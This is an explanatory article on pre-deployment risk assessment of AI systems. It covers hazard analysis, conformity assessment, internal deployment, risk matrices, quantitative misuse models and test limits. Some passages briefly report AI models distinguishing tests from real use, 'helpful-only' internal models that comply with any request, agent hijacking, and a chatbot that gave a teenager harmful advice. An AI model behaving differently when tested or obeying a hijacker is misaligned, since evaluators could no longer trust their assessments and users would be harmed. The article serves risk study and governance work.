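# Assessing the risks of AI systems before deployment: methods, conformity assessment and external review

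## What it means to assess a system's risks before release

Assessing an AI system's risks before release means working out what harm the system could do once people use it, how likely and how serious that harm would be, and whether the risk is acceptable. The developer, an outside firm or a government authority may do this work. The result can range from an internal memo to legal permission to sell the system. Much of the vocabulary comes from product safety, where engineers developed it for machines and household goods, and only some of it fits AI systems well.

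### Hazard, harm and risk in a hiring tool

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Suppose an employer has a tool that scores job applications, and a recruiter reads them from the highest score down. If the tool learned from past decisions in which recruiters marked people down for career gaps, its tendency to do the same is a hazard. It causes harm only once the employer uses the tool on real applicants and the recruiter stops reading before the end. If the recruiter stops at rank 100 of a thousand, for example, the harm could be a missed interview for a qualified woman who spent three years caring for a parent.

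Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The probability depends on how many people face the hazard, how often it produces a harmful event, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the damage. For a hiring tool, this could mean how many applicants have career gaps, how often the tool pushes them below the cut-off, and whether a recruiter would notice. The harm is modest if an applicant misses one interview, but more severe if every employer in a trade buys the same tool, because it could shut that applicant out of work.

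Suppose twenty of the thousand applicants are well qualified and have a career gap, and the tool drops ten of them below the line. The provider (the company that supplies the tool under its own name) then adds safeguards, which the guide calls risk reduction measures. It deletes employment dates from the input, but the tool can still infer some gaps from a short list of jobs, so four of the ten stay below the line. The employer then has someone read a random quarter of the low-ranked applications, which on average finds one of the four. The other three still miss an interview, so the residual risk for the twenty is a 15% chance of a missed interview.

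ISO/IEC put those safeguards in order, with changes to the design first, protective devices second and information for users last, because devices can fail and people can ignore instructions. A line in the manual telling recruiters not to trust the ranking would therefore be the weakest safeguard.

No test of the tool can determine whether three in twenty is acceptable. The guide defines tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", and safety as freedom from risk that exceeds that level. A "safe" product still carries some risk. The guide advises writers to avoid the adjective where they can, and to prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

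The guide's definition of harm also fits the hiring example poorly. It covers injury to health and damage to property or the environment, but not a missed interview. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines risk in almost the same way but doesn't define harm. However, its list of "serious incidents" includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so an assessor of a hiring tool has to count unfair treatment as well as injury.

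### What makes a harm foreseeable

An assessor can weigh only the hazards that somebody thinks of, and the search for them usually starts with the system's intended purpose. Under the AI Act, the provider sets this purpose through its instructions, technical documents, advertising and sales statements. A company that advertises a tool as a replacement for recruiters can't easily claim a narrower purpose by pointing to a manual that describes it as a sorting aid.

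The assessment also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which ISO/IEC define as unintended use that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". This includes the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. For example, a recruiter with a thousand applications and one afternoon to review them will probably reject everyone ranked below 100 without reading their applications, even if the manual advises against it. The European Commission's text adds interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. This would include applicants asking a chatbot to write what the ranking tool seems to score highly.

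There are also harms that nobody could have anticipated. How many is hard to say, partly because the answer depends on how broadly one describes a harm. Before an incident, a company can name a kind of harm but never the particular event. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,001 recorded AI incidents with the risk warnings that companies file with the US securities regulator. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filings from both before and after. When the researchers sorted incidents and warnings into 24 kinds of harm, they found that in half of these cases the company had disclosed no risk of that kind, before or after the incident. The share fell to 42% when they used seven broad categories, and to 26% when they counted a warning about any AI harm as a match.

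Broad warnings match more incidents, but they are of little use to a tester. For example, the statement "AI algorithms may be flawed" in a Microsoft filing counted as disclosing the kind of harm that occurred when the company's Bing chatbot made things up in long conversations.

Companies write these filings for investors and may leave out harms that cost them nothing, so the 50% is not the share of harms that nobody foresaw. The filings missed 98% of incidents involving disinformation and surveillance, damage to the news and information people rely on, or the concentration of power. These are familiar worries, and all 24 categories come from a catalogue that draws on 74 earlier frameworks. People with different interests could probably foresee much of what looks unforeseeable from inside a company.

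Whether a harm is foreseeable also depends on who is trying to foresee it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review written for governments, discusses the "unintended harm" that users suffer when a system malfunctions. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply from the field of system safety, objects to that framing. It argues that users may have no way to spot such a fault, but once developers know that it arises in ordinary use, they can foresee it and should take responsibility for it.

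Even a foreseeable harm can fall outside a legal duty. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most capable AI models, excludes from "catastrophic risk" any foreseeable risk from information that is already public in a substantially similar form. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act does not require those who deploy AI agents to anticipate new kinds of malicious use, such as someone hijacking an agent to act beyond its intended scope.

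### A chatbot has no single purpose

The distinction between intended use and misuse is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. If the provider offers help with more or less anything, almost every use is intended, and only what the terms of service forbid counts as misuse. For example, a recruiter might paste twenty CVs into the chatbot and ask for a ranking. The provider may never have considered hiring, even though this use was easy to predict.

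EU law partly addresses this by shifting the provider's obligations to a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk, for instance by turning it into a recruitment tool (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025, *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act*). That company must then assess a system whose underlying model it did not build. The original provider must cooperate and give the company the necessary information, unless the provider clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

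People use AI systems for many tasks that nobody anticipated, which makes it hard to assure safety across all of them (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls the existing methods for anticipating misuse immature. A chatbot's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools and other software they connect to it, and most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

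Some harms also build up too slowly for tests of single conversations to catch. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Over months and many separate chats, ChatGPT had given him harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times. It is surely "readily predictable human behaviour" for a lonely or distressed teenager to confide in a chatbot, so this kind of harm was foreseeable. But an assessor who read only one of the chats might not have seen it developing.

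The distinction between intended use and foreseeable misuse still helps with a chatbot if the assessor goes through groups of users and kinds of task one at a time, but it no longer limits how much there is to assess. A hiring tool's intended purpose gives the assessor a fair idea of where to stop, whereas for a chatbot someone has to choose which uses to examine, and that choice can decide the result of the assessment.

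### Forecasts and what comes after them

An assessment before release is a forecast of the harm a system might cause. Monitoring after release collects evidence from actual use so that the provider can correct faults. An incident investigation traces the causes of a particular harm, and liability rules determine who must pay for it.

A risk assessment made before release can later be used in court. In product liability cases, manufacturers' internal risk assessments routinely serve as evidence of which hazards they knew of or could have known of, according to *Operational Agency* (2026). This gives companies an incentive not to record hazards, because a written record makes it easier to prove that they knew. Leaving a hazard out may not protect them, however, since they can also be held liable for hazards they could have known about.

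Assessment before release can draw on some experience of real use as well as forecasts. The AI Act allows temporary testing in real-world conditions, and this does not count as putting the system on the market if certain requirements are met. A provider might try the hiring tool on live vacancies and learn things that laboratory tests would not show.

Risks need to be forecast before release because evidence of harm comes late, and companies don't always act on it. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date listed in a database, the listed date was a median of 117 days later. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its risk warning in a way that referred to the technology, product or harm involved. In the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review for governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026)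 describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Forecasting a system's risks before release is difficult, partly because AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Even an inconclusive forecast can change what a company does. In 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

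### Who assesses, and what the assessment can end in

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), a vocabulary for checking whether something meets stated requirements, provides the standard terms for assessors, based on their relation to the product. A first party provides the product, a second party has an interest in it as a user, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. An outside consultant who audits on the provider's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work.

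The same vocabulary counts regulators among the bodies that represent users, so a government review would be a second-party assessment. Treating government review separately is clearer, because a regulator with power over market entry can keep a product from everyone, whereas a customer can only decline to buy it.

| Assessor | Example with the hiring tool | What it can end in |
|---|---|---|
| First party | The provider, or a consultant it controls | A report, or a declaration that the tool meets the requirements |
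| Second party | An employer that tests the tool before buying it | A report and a decision to buy or not |
| Third party | A testing firm that neither supplies nor uses the tool | A report or a certificate |
| Government pre-market review | An authority that must approve the tool before sale, if the law required this | A permission or a refusal |

A test report gives results, such as how often the tool drops applicants with career gaps. For a declaration or a certificate, somebody must also review whether the evidence is adequate, decide that it shows the requirements are met, and sign a statement saying so. ISO/IEC reserve "declaration" for a first party's statement and "certification" for a third party's, and have no special word for a second party's. None of these statements is in itself a legal guarantee, and each covers only the specified requirements. If those requirements concern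 only record-keeping, a buyer cannot use the certificate to judge how the tool treats applicants with career gaps.

The law determines whether a product needs permission before release. A provider of a hiring tool in the EU does not need permission, because it assesses the tool itself and signs a declaration.

The vocabulary also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the result. A testing firm that the provider does not control may still lack impartiality if it hopes the provider will hire it again.

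### When is a system released?

Assessing a system before release assumes a clear moment of release that separates assessment from use. That moment is easy to identify for a hiring tool sold commercially, but often not for the most capable general-purpose models, because companies use them internally first, open them to outsiders in stages and then keep changing them.

A developer's engineers might start using a new model in January. The developer might then sell access to fifty business customers in March, open the model to the public in May, and ship an update in June.

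The most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that build them, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), and the word "deploy" in existing laws can often cover more than public release. Internal versions can be riskier than public ones. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can change code or launch training runs.

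Deployment can start on different dates under different laws. The AI Act covers supplying a system "for own use", so on Kwon and Casper's reading January could already count if the use takes place in the EU. California's SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, which happens in March, and by then the developer must publish a transparency report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that large developers' safety frameworks must also assess catastrophic risk from internal use, like that in January. These developers must review their assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act defines the word. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would ban non-compliant deployment only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so the ban wouldn't apply to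 a model used only in-house.

The June update raises the question of whether the system needs a new assessment. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's note. The developer sets its own criteria for what is substantial. For high-risk systems in the EU, a change is substantial if the original assessment did not plan for it and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Serban and colleagues explain that a system that keeps learning after sale needs no new assessment if the provider determined those changes in advance and assessed them the first time. Under either set of rules, small changes can escape reassessment. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that passes an assessment in January, then is retrained daily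 and gains new tools throughout February. Each step looks immaterial, but by March the model may have quite different abilities.

Which release was assessed matters for evidence as much as for law. A test result applies to one version of a model, with particular safeguards and tools. If a developer updates the model in June and harm follows in July, an investigator has to determine whether the test missed the hazard or the developer introduced it later. The phrase "assessed before release" is informative only if the version and audience are specified, such as the March version for business customers.

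Any such assessment still raises the question of who should carry it out, since the developer knows the system best but also has the most to gain from a favourable result. It also raises the question of whether the result predicts what happens once people use the system. If it does not, a more independent assessor would produce the same poor forecast.

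## Identifying hazards and estimating their risk

Assessors must find a system's hazards and then estimate how much harm each could do. Engineers have developed methods for both tasks since the 1950s, mostly for machines whose parts wear out or break. An AI system that learned its behaviour from data can cause harm even when no part has failed, so some of these methods suit it better than others.

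### Four methods for finding hazards

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a system part by part, or a process step by step. For each part or step, the analyst lists what it has to do, how it could fail, what would cause the failure and what would follow. Teams usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. For the hiring tool, the analyst might note that the software that reads CVs could garble a two-column layout, so that an applicant loses half her work history and drops down the ranking.

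FMEA suits faults of this kind, which occur in the ordinary software and data around a model, but it helps less with the model itself. A ranking model that marks people down for career gaps is reproducing the decisions it learned from, so an analyst who goes through the parts asking what could fail may never record this hazard. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), which examines safety engineering methods for machine learning, classes FMEA as a technique for improving reliability, but even a perfectly reliable model can treat the same group badly every time.

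In fault tree analysis, the analyst writes the harm, called the "top event", at the top of a diagram and works down through its possible causes. An AND gate joins causes that must happen together, and an OR gate joins causes where any one is enough. Given a probability for each cause at the bottom, the analyst can calculate the probability of the top event with simple arithmetic. An event tree starts with something going wrong and traces its possible outcomes, branching at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails. The first large-scale use of both methods was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on a workshop with 22 experts.

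These trees assume that engineers can list in advance the ways a system can fail. That is reasonable for a pump, but less so for a language model, which can give a wrong answer that looks just like a right one, for reasons its developers can't easily trace. An analyst can still draw a useful tree of everything around the model, and treat the model as a single component whose error rate is estimated by testing.

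A bow-tie diagram combines the two kinds of tree. The middle shows the moment when someone loses control of the hazard, such as a qualified applicant falling below the cut-off. The analyst draws lines from the causes on the left to this event, and from the event to its consequences on the right, then marks any barriers that should stop the sequence along each line. Deleting employment dates is a barrier on the left, and rereading rejected applications is one on the right. A manager with no engineering training can quickly see which lines have no barrier.

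Barriers in AI systems often aren't independent, though the diagram makes them look separate. If the provider replaces the second reader with a language model that learned from similar data, both may miss the same CVs. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply a similar analysis of pathways and barriers to human extinction, and deliberately assign no probabilities. They warn that evidence for one step of a pathway doesn't automatically support the rest, which is easy to forget once the diagram is finished.

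System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of broken parts. *RL-STPA* (2026), an adaptation for systems that learn by trial and error, lists five steps. For the hiring tool they might go like this:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here a qualified person loses the chance of a job because nobody reads her application.
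2. Draw the control structure, meaning who directs what and which information comes back. The recruiter decides whom to interview, and the ranking is most of what she has to go on.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. The recruiter stops reading at rank 100 while qualified people remain below it.
4. Ask why that would happen. She has one afternoon, and the screen doesn't show that applicant 101 scored almost as high as applicant 100.
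5. Turn the answers into requirements, for example that the tool must show when scores near the cut-off are close.

Nothing in this scenario has failed, and it could happen even with a perfectly accurate ranking if 150 of the thousand applicants were qualified. The control diagram would also show that the provider gets no feedback about good applicants whom the recruiter never saw. If the provider retrains the model on recruiters' decisions, the model will keep making the same mistake.

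STPA therefore suits AI systems better than FMEA does, but the standard version treats the model like any other component. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier adaptations and found that these missed causes inside the model and hazards from how developers collect data and train it. Their version adds both, and they tried it on an automatic emergency braking system. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) reworks the steps of STPA to cover harms other than death, injury and damage, as is needed for a hiring tool.

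The method also takes experts a lot of time, and companies mainly use it where lives are at stake, as in aviation. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) proposes using language models to reduce the work. The method deliberately leaves out likelihood, so a team that finds forty ways for the recruiter to go wrong still has to decide which to fix first.

With a general-purpose model, it is hard to know where to start looking for hazards. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) provides a checklist covering the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it has access to, and the areas of life it could affect. The assessor works forwards from a capability to possible harms and backwards from a harm to the capabilities it would require. This should reveal hazards that nobody has discussed before. But *A Methodology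 for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the resulting choice of scenarios as potentially overwhelming, so someone still has to decide which ones to study.

### The hiring tool as a fault tree

In a fault tree for the twenty well-qualified applicants with career gaps, after the provider has deleted employment dates, the top event is that one of them misses out on an interview. This happens only if the tool ranks her below 100th place and nobody corrects this afterwards, so an AND gate joins the two events.

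The tool can put her below the line in two ways. It can infer the gap from her short list of jobs, as it did for four of the twenty (20%), or the CV reader can garble her layout, which we assume happens to 5% of applicants. If the two faults are independent, the probability that she avoids both is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, so she has a 24% chance of falling below the line.

Suppose the employer's second reader checks a random quarter of the low-ranked applications and always recognises a good applicant. The reader will then miss 75% of the good applicants ranked low, so the risk that a good applicant misses an interview is 0.24 × 0.75 = 18%. If the reader can see the tool's score and defers to it half the time, the reader catches only one in eight of these applicants, and the risk rises to 21%.

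| Second reading | Chance that nobody rescues her | Chance of a missed interview | Expected missed interviews among the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter reread, score visible | 87.5% | 21% | 4.2 |
| Half reread, score visible | 75% | 18% | 3.6 |
| A quarter reread, score hidden | 75% | 18% | 3.6 |
| Half reread, score hidden | 50% | 12% | 2.4 |

Hiding the score from the second reader helps as much as doubling the number of applications she reads, and it costs almost nothing. People would be unlikely to notice this without drawing the tree and adding at least rough numbers.

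The numbers are very rough, though. With a sample of only twenty, four of them errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. The chance of a missed interview, with the score visible and a quarter reread, would then be about 9% to 41%. Better tests before release would narrow the range, but only for applicants like those tested.

A less obvious problem is that errors may not be independent. Suppose the same woman applies for similar jobs at three employers. If each employer had its own tool with a 24% error rate, and the errors were unrelated, she would fall below the cutoff at all three about 1.4% of the time. If all three used the same tool, it would probably treat her CV the same way each time, and the figure would be close to 24%. Engineers also worry about failures with a common cause in nuclear plants, but such failures are the norm when thousands of customers share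 the same software.

### The risk management cycle

Standards and laws make this work part of a longer cycle. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires the manufacturer to begin with a plan and criteria for acceptable risk. The manufacturer then identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risk of each, adds safeguards, and checks whether they work and whether they create new hazards. Deleting employment dates, for example, might lead the hiring tool to favour people whose experience is twenty years old, and that possibility would have to be analysed as a new hazard. Before release, the manufacturer judges the remaining risk as a whole. After release, it collects information from production and use, which may require it to repeat any of the earlier steps.

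ISO/IEC 23894, a risk management standard written for AI, has similar stages but defines risk differently. It follows ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, in which risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives and can include opportunities, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. A company could follow that approach carefully and treat the discrimination lawsuit as the risk, rather than the missed interview. Ziosi and colleagues also note that the standard, like most AI standards, predates general-purpose models and deals mainly with systems built for one task.

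The EU's AI Act takes the product-safety view for high-risk systems such as the hiring tool. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online copy of the Act's risk management rules, describes "a continuous iterative process" that runs for the whole life of the system. The provider must:

- identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose
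- estimate and evaluate the risks from that use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse
- evaluate other risks that come to light through monitoring after sale
- adopt measures to deal with the risks.

The measures follow the order in the ISO/IEC safety guide, which puts design first. Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has already set. For the hiring tool, the provider would have to decide what error rate counts as a pass before seeing the results.

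Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It may well exclude the harm caused when a whole trade buys the same tool, since no single provider controls how many employers become customers. The wording on misuse is also slightly unclear. The duty to adopt measures refers to the risks in the first item of the list, which mentions only intended use, so a provider might argue that it has to estimate misuse but not prevent it. That argument is probably weak, because a later paragraph on choosing measures refers to the whole list.

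The article doesn't specify which hazard analysis a provider should use. A European standard is meant to supply the details. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was published in May and follows much the same stages as ISO 14971. It "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". The text may still change, since the German public enquiry on the draft closed on 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's page for it.

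### How a risk matrix can rank risks the wrong way round

Many organisations estimate risk using a matrix, a table with probability along one side and severity along the other. The assessor puts each hazard in a cell, and the cell's colour or label gives the hazard's priority. A committee can fill in the matrix without precise figures, which probably explains why it is popular.

Suppose the provider of the hiring tool draws up a two-by-two risk matrix. A hazard is "likely" if it has a more than 50% chance of happening this year, and "severe" if it would wrongly deny more than 50 qualified people an interview. The provider rates a hazard as high risk if it is both likely and severe, medium if it is only one of these, and low if it is neither.

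| Hazard | Chance this year | Interviews lost if it happens | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update makes the career-gap error worse | 40% | 40 | Low | 16 |
| The CV reader fails on foreign formats | 10% | 60 | Medium | 6 |
| Someone sets a filter wrongly for one vacancy | 60% | 10 | Medium | 6 |

The update has an expected loss of 16 interviews, more than the CV reader and the filter combined, but a provider following the matrix would deal with those two first. The update rates low because it falls just short of both limits, while each of the others exceeds one limit and falls far below the other.

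Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that this weakness is general. It is worst when likely hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. A matrix can then be "worse than useless", meaning that a manager who followed it would do worse than one who chose at random. Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes under 10%, because very different risks fall in the same cell.

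It is less clear how often this happens with real hazards. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested a matrix on twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood. The common infections were mostly mild and the deadly ones very rare, a pattern that seemed likely to cause errors. The matrix still separated low from medium risks correctly, although it put risks that differed a thousandfold in the same "low" category. It reversed a ranking only when the researchers added invented infections that fitted the pattern in their data. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

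That seems about right for a first sorting of hazards. But a provider with estimates like those in the table has no reason to convert them into "low" and "medium", which would lose information. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for ranges and probability distributions throughout. Wisakanto and colleagues take a middle position for AI, keeping a form of matrix in which each band represents a wide, stated range of probability or harm.

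### Multiplying along a chain from attempt to harm

A quantitative risk model breaks a harm into the steps that lead to it and assigns a number to each. For the misuse of an AI model, Wisakanto and colleagues multiply the probability that the model has a dangerous capability, the probability that someone misuses the model if it has that capability, and the probability that the misuse leads to harm. The second and third are conditional probabilities because each is estimated as if the previous step has happened.

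SaferAI, a research organisation, has built some of the most detailed models of this kind. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine of them, each for a different sort of cyberattack. One covers criminal groups of about ten people who break into medium-sized companies, steal their data, encrypt their systems and demand a ransom. Without AI, the sum is:

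10 groups × 200 attempts a year each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million damage ≈ $102 million a year

Each figure comes from its own chain of estimates. To count the groups, the researchers began with about 700 criminals and gangs that rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that about 200 were groups of the right size and skill, and that 40% of these groups attacked companies of the right size. Of these, they estimated that 40% both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of that subset get in through unpatched software. That gives nine or ten groups, with a plausible range from 1 to 40. The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, such as a 65% chance of spreading from the first computer to the rest of the network.

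The number of attempts shows how uncertain such estimates can be. Criminals don't report their failed attacks, so the researchers worked back from successful ones. They assumed three to four successful attacks per person a year and a success rate of about 10%, which gave 350 attempts for a group of ten. Two other methods gave 150 and 400, and they settled on 200. But the model's own success rate was 6.4%, and with that rate the first method gives nearly 550 attempts, above the top of their plausible range (500).

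They checked the result against other evidence. The model implies a ransom income of about $210,000 per gang member before costs, which is believable. If all such criminals earned that much, total ransoms would be about $600 million a year, compared with one estimate of $813 million in actual payments in 2024. So the baseline is probably not absurd, at least for ransoms.

#### Asking experts what AI would change

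No records show how much an AI model of a given ability would help these groups, so the researchers asked cybersecurity experts. They approached 43, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor, the experts saw hacking tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated how the factor would change if criminals had an AI that could solve them. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. Then they discussed their differences and answered again. Each expert had to make 50 such estimates for this one risk model.

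Consulting experts on the other eight scenarios would have taken months more, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different specialists. On the ransomware model, where they could compare it with human experts, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the humans predicted a much larger rise in total damage, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also made odd errors. One gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing.

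To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a spread of results rather than a single figure. Each range below contains nine in ten of the draws. The ranges come from the simulated experts and assume that criminals have free use of the best AI of October 2025.

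| Factor | Single estimate without AI | Range with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 4 to 58 |
| Attempts per group a year | 200 | 71 to 588 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 0.4% to 15% |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.65 million | $0.28 million to $1.8 million |
| Total damage a year, with ransoms | $102 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion |

The top of the final range is about 200 times the bottom because the estimate multiplies several uncertain numbers. The researchers found that the four main factors contributed about equally to this spread, and they advise against using the exact figures for decisions. In two of the nine models, the estimated damage was lower with AI, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which removed some of the worst cases from the average.

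#### What the range leaves out

Even this wide range may be too narrow. Jackson and colleagues point out that most risk models treat their factors as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If an attack has ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about once in a thousand attempts when the steps are independent, but half the time when the same skill decides all ten. SaferAI's models partly address this by using estimates of each step's chance of success given that the previous step succeeded and given the AI's test scores. A full treatment needs an estimate for every pair of factors, which means 45 estimates for ten factors.

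The models also cover only the scenarios that people chose to model. Workshop participants thought that many current methods therefore give something like a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can help a company choose between safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe. However, the ransomware model also leaves out better defences, which tends to raise its risk estimate.

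Nobody can check most of these risk models against real events, and this is the hardest objection to answer. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that worry AI developers haven't happened, and even for ordinary cybercrime the records seldom show whether AI was involved. Using language models as experts is also circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system being assessed.

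Murray and colleagues reply, in their methodology paper, that a numerical estimate can at least be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times the damage and the following year's losses are not unusual, its builders know the model needs fixing. A prediction that risk will rise "significantly" cannot be checked this way. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models on different assumptions and looking for results they have in common. Two models might give very different totals but both show that one safeguard is more effective than another, which is enough for many decisions.

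### How much residual risk is acceptable?

Article 9 requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. It doesn't specify who judges or how much risk is acceptable. Under CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, the provider judges and must set objective criteria, but the draft specifies no acceptable level. Other fields have tried three kinds of criterion for acceptable risk.

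#### A numeric limit

US aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. For one aircraft in constant flight, that is once in about 114,000 years. Such a limit is clear and applies equally to every manufacturer.

It is difficult to show that a system meets this limit. Testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure to give 95% confidence. Aircraft engineers instead calculate the risk from the known failure rates of duplicated parts, as in a fault tree, but a learned model has no such parts. A looser limit doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a regulator allowed $500 million a year in damage from AI-assisted ransomware of the kind SaferAI modelled. The risk would be acceptable at the simulation's most likely value, about $103 million, but more than three times the limit at the upper end of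 the range, $1.75 billion. The regulator would have to choose which value to use, and that choice would affect the decision more than the exact limit would.

Expressing risk as a single number also means adding up harms that people may not want to trade against each other, such as lost money and unfair treatment. The draft European standard has a separate annex on acceptability criteria for interference with fundamental rights.

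#### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the benefit it brings. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects this principle with the Act's "acceptable" residual risk. The two standards don't match exactly, because Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", a phrase that doesn't mention cost.

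For the hiring tool, ALARP would clearly require hiding the score from the second reader. Rereading half of the 900 low-ranked applications instead of a quarter would then add 225 applications, or about eleven hours of work at three minutes each, and save an expected 1.2 interviews among the twenty applicants. Most people would probably say this is worth doing. The employer might disagree, because it pays for the extra work and loses nothing when an applicant misses an interview.

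One objection to the principle of reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is that the party weighing the cost is often not the one that suffers the harm. Another is that the principle sets no ceiling. If a tool wrongly rejected a third of some group and no affordable measure would reduce the errors, the risk would already count as ALARP. British regulators therefore add an upper limit, above which a risk is intolerable whatever it costs to reduce, and setting that limit again requires a number.

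#### Capability thresholds

The developers of the most capable models mostly use a third criterion, set out in their published safety frameworks. They name a dangerous ability, such as giving meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon, and commit to stronger safeguards or a pause if tests show that a model has it. This avoids most of the estimates in a model like SaferAI's, because a company can test for an ability before release but can only guess how many criminals would use it.

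But a model's risk depends on more than its abilities. Two models with the same score could pose very different risks if anyone can download one and only a few screened laboratories can use the other. Murray and colleagues object that a company which doesn't measure risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are enough. The thresholds are also often worded vaguely. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for the help a model gives a would-be attacker, which they say addresses the right worry but lacks the numbers needed to enforce it consistently. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, one company could call that a doubling and another a rise of one percentage point, and both could say they had applied the threshold.

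## What tests before release can show

Nearly every estimate of risk made before release relies on some kind of test. The error rates in the hiring tool's fault tree came from a test on twenty applicants, and SaferAI's ransomware estimates depended on which hacking tasks an AI could solve. Each kind of test supports a different conclusion, and people can easily draw a broader one than the test justifies.

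### From old data to real users

The cheapest test measures accuracy on held-out data, which are past cases that the developer did not use in training. The provider of the hiring tool might hold out 2,000 old applications and check how often the ranking agrees with the recruiters' decisions. A high score is good evidence that the tool will do as well on new applications from the same source. But if the recruiters marked applicants down for career gaps, a tool that does the same will score higher, so the score is not evidence of fairness.

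An AI system that scores well in one place may do worse in another. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a proposed set of tests for medical AI, describes a model from the software company Epic that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had passed internal tests, but when outside researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed 67% of sepsis cases, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Epic has since revised it.

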